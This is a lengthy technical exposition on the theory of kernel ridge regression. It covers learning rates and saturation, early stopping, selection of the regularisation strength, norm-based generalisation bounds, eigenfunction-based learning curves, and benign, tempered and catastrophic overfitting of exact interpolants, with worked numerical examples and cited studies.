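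Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, prove this rate for 1 < c ≤ 2. They measure the size of the problem by the effective dimension, Σ_j t_j/(t_j + τ), which is the large-sample counterpart of the effective degrees of freedom. They show that no learning algorithm achieves a faster rate over the whole class of distributions with the same b and c. At c = 1, their upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

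The kernel min(x, x') with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 has b = 2. If c = 2, then τ should fall like n^(−2/5), and the error falls like n^(−4/5). With a thousand times as much data, τ should be about 16 times smaller and λ about 63 times larger, and the error falls by a factor of about 250. A value of τ or λ tuned on a small sample is therefore likely to be wrong for a large one.

### Saturation

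If the target is smoother still, with c above 2, the best possible rate keeps improving but the rate for kernel ridge regression does not. For any τ > 0, the fit shrinks the target's component along the first eigenfunction by a fraction τ/(t_1 + τ), and the shrinkage is weakest there. This fraction is proportional to τ when τ is small, so the squared bias cannot fall faster than τ², however smooth the target is.

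The resulting limit on the rate is called the saturation effect. It had been a conjecture for decades when Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) proved it in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*. For any nonzero target with c at least 2, the error cannot fall faster than n^(−2b/(2b+1)) under any choice of τ that tends to zero. The proof assumes that the noise does not vanish and that the kernel is slightly smoother than merely continuous. For the kernel min(x, x'), the limit is n^(−0.8), while the best possible rate for a target with c = 4 is about n^(−0.89).

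Li and colleagues tested this kernel on a sine-wave target that is smooth enough for any c, running 100 trials at each sample size. They set τ by the formula for several assumed values of c. The measured error of kernel ridge regression fell fastest with c = 2, at n^(−0.80). With c = 3.5, the rate slowed to n^(−0.54) because τ fell too slowly and the bias dominated. Gradient descent with the corresponding stopping times improved from n^(−0.78) to n^(−0.85) as the assumed c rose from 2 to 3.5. Saturation concerns how fast the error falls in large samples, so it does not imply that kernel ridge regression is less accurate than gradient descent on any particular data set.

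### Early stopping

Gradient descent avoids saturation because it shrinks the eigendirections differently. Start from zero and use steps of size η on the sum of the squared losses. Each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − 2ημ, so after t steps the fit keeps the fraction

1 − (1 − 2ημ)^t

of the labels in that direction. For small μ this is about 2ηtμ, and the ridge fraction is about μ/λ, so t steps correspond roughly to λ = 1/(2ηt). Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, describe both methods as low-pass filters, which mostly keep the directions with large eigenvalues. Stopping early therefore regularises the predictor without any penalty term.

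The correspondence between gradient descent and ridge regression is weaker for large eigenvalues. In the two-point example with η = 0.1, seven steps of gradient descent keep 0.52 of the component along (1, −1), close to the 0.5 that ridge regression keeps at λ = 0.5. But they keep 0.92 of the component along (1, 1), compared with 0.75 for ridge regression. In directions with large eigenvalues, the error of gradient descent shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t, while that of ridge regression shrinks only in proportion to λ.

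Stopping too late lets the predictor fit the noise, so the number of steps must be chosen as carefully as λ. Yao and colleagues give a stopping rule that depends on the smoothness of the target, though they describe their own error rates as suboptimal. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, propose a rule for computing the stopping time from the training data, without holding any examples back. Early stopping can also save computation, because each gradient step takes on the order of n² operations, while solving the ridge equations directly takes on the order of n³.

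### Choosing λ and the kernel width

The formulas for τ contain b and c, which are rarely known. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, ten parts and predicts each part using a model trained on the other nine. We repeat this for a range of values of λ and keep the one with the smallest average error. Because we selected that error for being small, it tends to underestimate the error on new data, so an unbiased estimate requires data that we did not use to choose λ.

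For kernel ridge regression, we can compute the leave-one-out errors without retraining, using the formula r_i = α_i/G_ii from the previous section. Once we have the eigenvectors of K, computing these errors for each further value of λ takes about n² operations. Generalised cross-validation simplifies the calculation by dividing every training error by 1 − d/n, where d is the effective degrees of freedom.

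Cross-validation needs enough data to be reliable. In the two-point example with labels 2 and 0, the leave-one-out residuals are 2 and −1/(1 + λ). The sum of their squares keeps falling as λ grows, so minimising it sends λ to infinity and the predictions to zero everywhere.

The kernel's width is usually chosen together with λ, since it also regularises the predictor. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant s is equivalent to dividing λ by s, because sμ/(sμ + λ) = μ/(μ + λ/s). Changing the width of a Gaussian kernel does something that no change in λ can do, which is to alter the eigenvalues relative to one another. Let ρ be the kernel value between the two training inputs of the example, so that the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. At λ = 0.5:

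| Kernel | ρ | Fraction kept of (1, 1) | Fraction kept of (1, −1) | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 | (1.33, 0.00) |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | (1.25, 0.25) |
| Wide | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.02 | (0.82, 0.78) |

With the wide kernel, the predictor gives nearly the same value at both inputs, even though their labels differ. With the narrow kernel, it has a separate bump at each training input and is close to zero everywhere else, and no choice of λ will make it generalise between distant inputs.

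### When the best λ is zero or negative

The formula (K + λI)⁻¹y still gives a predictor when λ is negative, as long as −λ is smaller than every eigenvalue of K. The fractions μ/(μ + λ) are then greater than 1, so the fit exaggerates the labels. With λ = −0.1, the fitted values in the two-point example are (2.32, −0.18). This predictor minimises the objective within the span of the data, but the objective has no minimum over the whole RKHS. Adding ever larger multiples of a function that is zero at every training point, but not everywhere, leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the negative penalty without limit. The representer theorem therefore does not apply, and we have to assume the kernel expansion because we cannot derive it from the minimisation.

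A negative λ can still improve accuracy if the data already cause too much shrinkage. Suppose each input has many tiny irrelevant features, independent across examples. Their inner products add about the same amount q to every diagonal entry of K and almost nothing elsewhere, so training behaves as if the regularisation strength were λ + q. In the two-point example with noise variance 1, the best value of λ + q was about 0.37, so if q = 0.5, the best λ is about −0.13. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a similar result for linear regression, in which the best ridge penalty is the usual optimum minus the regularisation that noise in the data already supplies.

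*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives more general conditions. It covers linear ridge regression, which is kernel ridge regression with the linear kernel, as the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the best λ is never negative when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples, it is negative if the target depends mainly on the high-variance features and the noise is low enough. If the true weights are random, with equal variances and no correlation, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of each weight, and so is positive. This value remains the best even if the test inputs have a different distribution.

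Other differences between training and test data can make the best λ negative even with fewer features than examples. In one simulation by Patil and colleagues, the true weights at test time are twice those in training, so exaggerating the training labels brings the predictions closer to the truth. They also predicted the values of handwritten digits from images. As they removed more digits from the test set, the best λ, on their averaged scale, fell from 1.03 with all digits to 0 without 3 and 4, and to −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4.

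With the best regularisation strength λ for each sample size, the limiting error provably never rises as the number of examples per feature increases. With a fixed λ it can rise, so adding data without retuning λ may make predictions worse. Most software searches only positive values of λ, which can give a noticeably larger error when there are more features than examples. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) surveys related work, including cross-validation over ranges that extend below zero and kernel problems in which little or no penalty works well.

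## Why the finite form does not ensure accurate prediction

Suppose we replace the labels of a training set with coin flips. If the kernel is Gaussian and the inputs are distinct, the Gram matrix K is invertible, so the coefficients K⁻¹y fit the random labels exactly. Kernel ridge regression with any λ > 0 also returns a kernel expansion on the same points. The predictor therefore has the same form whether the labels follow a real pattern or come from coin flips, even though no predictor can guess new coin flips correctly more than half the time on average. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* notes that kernel methods can memorise random data and yet reach small errors on standard data sets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

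The finite form also allows very different predictions far from the data. In the two-point example, the input 5 has kernel values of 2^(−25) with the training input 0 and 2^(−16) with the training input 1. If both labels are between −2 and 2, neither coefficient exceeds 4 in absolute value, so the prediction at 5 is within 0.0001 of zero for any λ. With the kernel 1 + xx' and the original labels 2 and 0, the exact fit has coefficients 4 and −2, which give the line 2 − 2x and a prediction of −8 at 5. Both exact fits are kernel expansions with zero training error. Which one predicts better depends on the true function, and the representer theorem has no assumptions about that function.

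### What a bound on the norm adds

A small norm rules out most coin-flip labellings. To see this, let s_1, …, s_n be independent coin flips with values ±1, and ask how well any function of norm at most B can match them. By the reproducing property,

(1/n) Σ_i s_i f(x_i) = (1/n) ⟨f, Σ_i s_i k(·, x_i)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value over all such f is B/n times the norm of Σ_i s_i k(·, x_i). The square of that norm is Σ_i Σ_j s_i s_j k(x_i, x_j). Averaging over the coin flips removes every term with i ≠ j and leaves Σ_i k(x_i, x_i). Since the average of a norm is at most the square root of the average squared norm,

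average best match ≤ (B/n)·√(Σ_i k(x_i, x_i)) ≤ B·sup_x √k(x, x) / √n.

The left-hand side is the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions with norm at most B. It bounds the gap between training and test error. To see why, compare the training set with a second independent sample of n examples. Exchanging the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so we can give each difference in loss a random sign. Each sample then contributes one match with coin flips, which explains the factor of 2 in the result. For the hinge loss and a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f of norm at most B satisfies

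error rate ≤ average clipped hinge loss + 2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For B = 10 and δ = 0.05, the terms after the training loss add up to 0.21 with 10,000 examples and 0.02 with a million. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

We have to choose B before seeing the data, and we can do this using λ. The zero function has a total hinge loss of n, so an SVM without an offset always has λ‖f‖² ≤ n. We can therefore set B = √(n/λ), which makes the middle term 2/√λ. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1,000, the terms after the training loss add up to 0.075, compared with 0.26 in the stability bound of the previous section.

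The norm needed to fit the labels also distinguishes learning from memorising. The smallest squared norm that fits labels y exactly is y·K⁻¹y. If k(x, x) = 1, the average of this quantity over labels of ±1 chosen by coin flips is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of K, which is at least n because the eigenvalues add up to n. Fitting random labels therefore takes a norm of about √n or more, and the bound becomes useless. If the labels are instead the values of some function f_0 in the RKHS, the norm needed never exceeds ‖f_0‖, regardless of the number of examples.

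A target with a large norm needs a large B and so more data, and a target outside the RKHS has no finite norm. For example, the RKHS of the kernel min(x, x') on the interval from 0 to 1 consists of functions with f(0) = 0, and the squared norm is the integral of the squared slope. A step from 0 to 1 at the input ½ is not in this space, but a ramp of width w around ½ is, with norm 1/√w. If the inputs are spread evenly, the ramp's average distance from the step is w/4. A narrower ramp is closer to the step but has a larger norm, which increases the complexity term, of order 1/√(wn). The distance and the complexity term balance when w shrinks like n^(−1/3), and their sum then falls at the same rate, compared with n^(−1/2) for the complexity term when the target is in the RKHS. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as much data for the step, and 100 times as much for a target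 in the RKHS.

Norm bounds can also be far too pessimistic for kernels that interpolate noisy labels, as the next section explains.

### Rich kernels and consistency

The step function is learnable in the long run because functions in the RKHS come arbitrarily close to it on average. Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel*, calls a continuous kernel on a compact set of inputs universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate every continuous function to within any chosen tolerance at every input. The Gaussian kernel and exp(x·x') are both universal. The features of exp(x·x') are all the products of input coordinates, and multiplying two such products gives another one, so combinations of these features can approximate any continuous function by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A polynomial kernel of fixed degree is not universal, since its RKHS contains only polynomials up to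 that degree.

Universality leads to consistency, meaning that the classifier's error rate approaches the Bayes risk as n grows. Steinwart proves this for soft-margin SVMs with a Gaussian kernel when every input has the same probability, possibly zero, of a wrong label. The proof requires λ to grow like n^(1−β), for some β between 0 and 1/d, where d is the input dimension. The averaged strength λ/n then falls so slowly that, in ten dimensions, a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by less than half. If the classes are a positive distance apart, a constant C is enough. With polynomial kernels, an SVM can do arbitrarily badly even on simple problems without noise. Whether SVMs could be consistent for every distribution was an open question in 2001, and Steinwart soon showed that they can be with universal kernels.

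Consistency gives no error bound for any particular sample size, and no method can provide one that holds for all distributions. Suppose the input space is divided into 100n equally likely cells, and one coin flip fixes the label of each cell. The labels contain no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero, but n examples reveal the labels of at most n cells. On the other cells, which make up at least 99% of the total, every learning method is wrong half the time on average. For each method and each n, some labelling therefore gives an expected error rate of at least 49.5%. A useful guarantee has to assume something about the target, such as the smoothness conditions behind the learning rates in the previous section.

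### Matching the kernel to the target

Those rates describe the error only up to unknown constants. A more precise account starts from the eigenfunctions φ_1, φ_2, … of the kernel, which satisfy

average over x' of k(x, x')φ_i(x') = t_i φ_i(x),

where t_1 ≥ t_2 ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the integral operator from the previous section. We scale each φ_i so that its average square is 1. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, and we can write the target as Σ_i v_i φ_i. Its squared RKHS norm is Σ_i v_i²/t_i, so a target has a large norm if much of it lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues.

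In large samples, the fraction μ/(μ + λ) that kernel ridge regression keeps along an eigenvector of K is close to t_i/(t_i + λ/n). In a finite sample, a larger number κ takes the place of λ/n. (The same letter stood for a bound on √k(x, x) in the stability result.) Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive equivalent formulas for it. In the notation of Simon and colleagues, the average predictor contains the fraction

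p_i = t_i/(t_i + κ)

of the target's component along φ_i, and κ is the positive solution of

n = Σ_i t_i/(t_i + κ) + λ/κ.

With noise of variance σ² in the training and test labels, the expected squared error on new data is

(Σ_i (1 − p_i)² v_i² + σ²) · n/(n − Σ_i p_i²).

The sum in the first bracket is the squared bias. The last factor accounts for the variation between training sets.

Suppose a kernel has only two nonzero eigenvalues, t_1 = 1 and t_2 = 0.01, with λ = 1 and no noise. Error is scaled so that predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1 when the target is either eigenfunction.

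| n | κ | Fraction learned of φ_1 | Fraction learned of φ_2 | Error if the target is φ_1 | Error if the target is φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.000001 | 0.008 |

The eigenvalue of φ_2 is a hundredth of that of φ_1, and learning φ_2 takes about a hundred times as much data. Ten examples give an error of 0.011 for φ_1, and a thousand give 0.008 for φ_2. The representer theorem applies to every entry in the table. With two examples, the predictor for φ_2 is worse than predicting zero, because it fits the few observed values of φ_2 with a multiple of φ_1. Simon and colleagues show that the error at first rises as examples are added for every eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, here below about 0.25.

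Many extra eigenfunctions with tiny eigenvalues that sum to q would add a term of about q/κ to the equation for κ. Like the tiny irrelevant features in the previous section, they would in effect raise λ by q.

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a kernel suits a task by the share of the target's weight, the sum of the v_i², that lies on the first few eigenfunctions. They compared telling 0 from 1 with telling 8 from 9 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the kernel of a very wide two-layer neural network. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the target for 0 and 1 had more of its weight on the leading eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster as the training set grew. The formula predicted both learning curves closely. It also covers targets outside the RKHS, since it only requires the sum of the v_i² to be finite.

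The derivations of these learning curves are not rigorous. Canatar and colleagues use the replica method from statistical physics, and Simon and colleagues replace the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones. Both groups found that their curves agreed well with experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Simon and colleagues prove one exact result about any complete set of uncorrelated targets with average square 1. Each target's score is the average product of the target and the predictor learned from it. For an eigenfunction, this score is the learned fraction. Whatever the kernel, the scores sum to n when λ = 0 and to less than n when λ > 0. If there are M possible inputs, all equally likely, the set contains M targets, so the mean score is at most n/M. A kernel that scores above n/M on some targets must therefore score below it on others.

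### Polynomial targets in many dimensions

Many common kernels, such as the Gaussian and polynomial kernels, are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves the kernel's value unchanged. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are polynomials, and all those of the same degree ℓ have the same eigenvalue. When d is large, there are about d^ℓ/ℓ! eigenfunctions of degree ℓ. Since the eigenvalues of a kernel add up to the average of k(x, x), each eigenvalue of degree ℓ is at most of order d^(−ℓ). Learning the degree-ℓ part of a target therefore takes on the order of d^ℓ examples.

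Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that the finite form can limit a predictor's accuracy. Their proof starts from the representer theorem, which makes every solution a weighted sum of n functions of the form h(x·x_i/d). If n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then even the best possible weights, chosen with knowledge of the target, give an error at least as large as that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ, up to an amount that vanishes as d grows.

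Kernel ridge regression reaches the limit when n is between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) and λ is small enough, under mild conditions on the kernel. It then learns the polynomial part of the target up to degree ℓ and almost nothing else. For the target x_1³ − 3x_1, which depends on a single coordinate, no method of this kind does noticeably better than predicting zero until n is close to d³.

The exact result on learned fractions gives a bound in a specific dimension. The sphere in 100 dimensions has 5,049 independent eigenfunctions of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. By symmetry, all the degree-3 eigenfunctions have the same expected learned fraction, so with 30,000 examples it is at most 30,000/171,600, or about 0.17. Simon and colleagues also prove that the error for a target with average square 1 is at least (1 − p)², where p is the target's expected learned fraction. For a purely cubic target,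 kernel ridge regression therefore has at least 68% of the error of predicting zero everywhere.

Classical theory gives little guidance at such sample sizes. Its error bounds for functions with β derivatives have the form n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the sample size and d is the input dimension. With d = 100 and β = 2, halving the bound takes 67 million times as much data.

Real inputs are rarely spread evenly over a sphere. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) study targets that depend on only d_0 of the d input directions, with inputs that vary more along those directions, where their variance is r² times as large as along the others. The larger of d_0 and d/r² then replaces d in the barrier. If d = 1,000, d_0 = 10 and r² = 100, this effective dimension is 10, so the quadratic part of the target needs on the order of a hundred examples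 instead of a million. Most of the variance in images is in coarse patterns, which also largely determine the labels. When Ghorbani and colleagues added fine-grained noise to pictures of clothing, the kernel methods quickly lost accuracy, and a neural network lost less.

### Predicting learning curves on real data

Applying the learning-curve formula to real data normally requires computing the eigenvalues of a large Gram matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replace this step with an approximation. They rotate the inputs to their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a normal distribution, evaluated on these components. Each eigenvalue is the product of the components'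 variances, each raised to that component's degree in the eigenfunction, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the total degree.

With a wide Gaussian kernel, each power of a component in a function multiplies the function's relative eigenvalue by the component's variance divided by the squared kernel width. If this ratio is 0.1 for the leading component and 0.001 for a minor one, a quadratic function of the leading component has a relative eigenvalue of 0.01, while a linear function of the minor one has 0.001. The kernel method therefore learns the quadratic function before the linear one, which is the reverse of the order on a sphere.

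Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for normally distributed inputs in two limiting cases, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel. They used the approximation to predict learning curves on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, and the predictions matched the measured errors well. For tasks with real labels, they first had to estimate from those labels how much of the target lay along each polynomial.

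The approximation fails if the kernel is too narrow. For kernels that are not smooth where the two inputs coincide, such as the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖/σ), it also requires the inputs to have a high effective dimension, so that they all have similar lengths. It works less well on MNIST and tabular data than on more complex images, whose principal components are closer to normally distributed.

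Another approach estimates the test error from the training data alone. The kernel alignment risk estimator, which Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) use in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, is

(average of α_i²) / (average of G_ii)², with G = (K + λI)⁻¹.

This is the generalised cross-validation of the previous section in another notation. For the two-point example with labels 2 and 0 and λ = 0.5, it gives 1.25/0.75², or 2.22. The estimate depends on the kernel and the labels but not on the true function, so we can use it to compare kernels.

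Schwab and colleagues minimised this estimate by adjusting the parameters of a kernel defined as the inner product of a neural network's parameter gradients at two inputs. They trained on 1,000 examples from MNIST and 1,000 from Higgs, a particle-physics data set. On Higgs, with the best regularisation strength for each kernel, the adjusted kernel had a lower test error than the same type of kernel taken from a conventionally trained network, for all six network sizes tested. On MNIST, the improvement was greatest for the deeper networks. In every comparison, both kernels produced expansions on the same 1,000 training points.

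## Kernel machines that fit their training data exactly

If the Gram matrix K is invertible, kernel ridge regression has a well-defined limit as λ falls to zero. The coefficients (K + λI)⁻¹y tend to K⁻¹y, and the predictor tends to

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where k(x) is the list of kernel values k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_n). This function fits every training label exactly and is still in the span of the data. Infinitely many other functions in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel also fit the labels, but this one has the smallest norm, so it is called the minimum-norm interpolant. Gradient descent from zero also leads to it, as noted earlier.

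### The case against exact fits

Suppose each label is a true value plus independent noise with variance σ². An exact fit reproduces all the noise at the training points, which is why textbooks treat a positive λ as essential. The norm bounds of the previous section also support using a positive λ, because they become useless when the predictor has to fit noise. On the classical view, as described in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022), an interpolating method should typically generalise no better than a random function.

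### Experiments with exact fits

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found otherwise on six real data sets and two synthetic ones. They fitted the training data exactly by computing K⁻¹y directly for Gaussian and Laplace kernels. They also trained the same kernels with an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent and measured the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data (epochs). The table compares the exact fit with the best of those five stopping times.

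| Test error (%) | Gaussian, exact | Gaussian, best stop | Laplace, exact | Laplace, best stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S (noisy speech) | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

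Choosing the stopping time by its test error biases the comparison towards early stopping, but the exact fit is still at most 2.6 points worse with the Gaussian kernel and 0.1 points worse with the Laplace kernel. Both kernels misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the exact fit is not the main reason, since stopping earlier barely reduces the error.

These labels might contain little noise, so Belkin and colleagues added some. If we replace 10% of the labels in a ten-class problem with random ones, 9% of all labels become wrong. If the noise in its training labels did no harm, a classifier with error rate e on clean labels then has an error rate of 9% + 0.9e on test labels with the same corruption. The last column below gives this error rate for 15,000 MNIST training images.

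| Test error (%) | No added noise | 10% noise | 10% noise, if harmless in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, exact fit | 2.39 | 11.41 | 11.15 |
| Gaussian, exact fit | 2.07 | 12.16 | 10.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 21.21 | 13.14 |
| Vote of 5 neighbours | 4.32 | 13.06 | 12.89 |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits its training labels exactly. Training noise raised its error by 8 points, compared with 0.3 for the Laplace kernel and 1.3 for the Gaussian. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the kernel classifiers performed well above chance. On a synthetic problem with two overlapping classes in 50 dimensions, the interpolant's error stayed within 5 points of the Bayes risk of about 16%, with or without added noise.

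### Why norm bounds do not explain the results

On the other synthetic problem, whose classes barely overlap, corrupting 1% of the labels increased the interpolant's norm more than tenfold and left its accuracy close to the best possible. Belkin and colleagues prove that such growth is unavoidable for the Gaussian kernel. If the labels contain noise, then with high probability any function that classifies every training point correctly, and does so by a fixed margin on a fixed share of them, has a norm of at least

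A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants and d is the input dimension.

The proof considers the set of functions with norm at most R. The fat-shattering dimension of this set, a measure of its capacity, is at most of order (log R)^d. If this is small compared with n, every function in the set has nearly the same hinge loss on the training set as on new data. Label noise keeps the loss on new data above some positive number, so no function in the set can have zero training loss. Fitting the labels therefore requires (log R)^d to be of order n. Most available bounds grow with a power of the norm and shrink only with a power of n, so for exact fits they go to infinity as n grows.

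The theorem concerns very large n. For MNIST, d is 784, so n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 even with 60,000 examples, and the measured norms are better evidence at that size.

How easily a kernel fits noise does not predict its test accuracy. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel took 873 epochs to fit random labels and 20 to fit the real ones, while the Laplace kernel took 7 and 4. The two kernels still had similar test errors.

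### How high dimension can replace the penalty

Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, identify one way an exact fit can generalise. They study kernels of the form h(x·x'/d), where h is nonlinear and the input dimension d grows in proportion to n. The input coordinates are independent up to a linear transformation. For two different inputs, x·x'/d is then close to 0, where h is almost a straight line. For an input paired with itself, x·x/d is close to v, the average variance of a coordinate.

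Off the diagonal, K therefore nearly equals the Gram matrix of the linear kernel h(0) + h'(0)x·x'/d. On the diagonal, it is larger by

q = h(v) − h(0) − h'(0)v.

Computing K⁻¹y without a penalty is thus almost the same as ridge regression with the linear kernel and λ = q. For h(t) = e^t and v = 1, q is e − 2, or about 0.72. A linear h has no curvature, so q = 0. This hidden penalty works like the one from tiny irrelevant features, described earlier. One limitation is that the predictor is nearly linear in x.

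The value of q also has to suit the data. Liang and Rakhlin's error bound has a variance term and a bias term. With n = 500 examples in d = 100 dimensions, the variance term is 14.3 and the bias term is 0.08, up to constant factors, when a few directions hold most of the inputs' variance. When the variance is spread more evenly, the terms are 0.19 and 1.62. If d is much larger than n and q is about (n/d)^(2/3), both terms shrink like (n/d)^(1/3). For inputs from a spherical normal distribution, the variance stays large and interpolation performs poorly.

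Liang and Rakhlin also used a Gaussian kernel to separate each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with λ equal to 0, 0.1 or 1. The exact fit (λ = 0) had the lowest test error for every pair. But MNIST labels are nearly free of noise, so this result is weaker evidence about noisy data than Belkin and colleagues' experiments with corrupted labels.

### Why exact fits fail in fixed dimension

If the dimension stays fixed while n grows, the hidden penalty does not appear. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves that the Laplace interpolant's error then stays above a positive constant with probability approaching 1. The theorem covers odd dimensions and every kernel width, including widths chosen after seeing the data.

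The proof has two cases, depending on how the kernel width compares with the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, which is of order n^(−1/d). If the kernel is at least about that wide, the interpolant cannot change much over shorter distances. Its error at each training point equals the noise there, so it remains wrong in a surrounding region with volume of order 1/n. Summed over a constant fraction of the n points, these regions contribute a constant error. If the kernel is much narrower, the interpolant falls towards zero between the training points and misses the true function.

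In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) extend the result to a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy. They place N inputs evenly around a circle, or on a similar grid in higher dimensions, where they can calculate the error exactly. On the circle, waves with frequencies i, i + N, i + 2N and so on coincide at every input. The interpolant divides each observed component among these waves in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients.

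With a wide kernel, one coefficient dominates, almost all the noise stays in one wave, and the squared error from noise is close to σ². If m coefficients are equal, each wave receives 1/m of the amplitude, and the error from noise falls to σ²/m. But the interpolant divides the true function in the same way, which adds a squared error equal to a fraction 1 − 1/m of that function's average square. Narrowing the kernel therefore reduces the error from noise but increases the error from dividing the true function. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that no width makes both errors vanish.

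### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An error that does not vanish may still be small, so Mallinar and colleagues divide learning methods into three classes by their limiting test error on noisy labels. For regression, overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it approaches a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

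They classify kernels using the learning-curve formula of the previous section. In the limit, the test error, including the noise in the test labels, is

σ²·n/(n − Σ_i p_i²),

where p_i is the fraction learned of the i-th eigenfunction. When λ = 0, the p_i sum to n. If the interpolant learns n eigenfunctions almost completely and the rest hardly at all, Σ_i p_i² is close to n and the error explodes. If it learns a tiny fraction of each of very many eigenfunctions, Σ_i p_i² is small compared with n, and the noise does little harm.

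Suppose the eigenvalues are t_i = i^(−b) for some b > 1, so that p_i = 1/(1 + κi^b). Replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives Σ_i p_i² = (1 − 1/b)Σ_i p_i = (1 − 1/b)n. The test error therefore tends to bσ², which includes σ² from the noise in the test labels.

| Eigenvalues, with λ = 0 | Limiting test error | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·log²i) | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−b), b > 1 | bσ² | Tempered |
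| i^(−log i) or faster | Infinite | Catastrophic |

Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel in fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for overfitting to be benign. The Laplace kernel has b = 1 + 1/d, which gives an excess error of σ²/d. Overfitting with the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a general criterion. Let r_k be the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of those eigenvalues. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For the power law, the limit is b − 1.

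The formula is only approximate, as the Laplace kernel in one dimension shows. With many inputs, the interpolant is nearly a straight line between neighbouring training points. At a fraction s of the way from one point to the next, the noise in their labels contributes a variance of ((1 − s)² + s²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3. The formula gives σ², so it classifies the kernel correctly but overstates the excess error. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) reports a larger discrepancy. In simulations on a disc, a Laplace kernel was tempered but a neural tangent kernel was catastrophic, although both have power-law eigenvalues.

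In Mallinar and colleagues' theorem, overfitting is benign for any fixed λ > 0, even though the penalty's weight relative to the n losses tends to zero. With b = 2 and 10,000 examples, noise adds an excess error of σ² when λ = 0. When λ = 1, Σ_i p_i² is only about 77, and noise adds less than 0.01σ². Mallinar and colleagues saw all three behaviours when they trained kernels on pure noise, with inputs on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel was benign with λ = 0.1. Without a penalty it was catastrophic, though in higher dimensions its error began to rise only at larger n.

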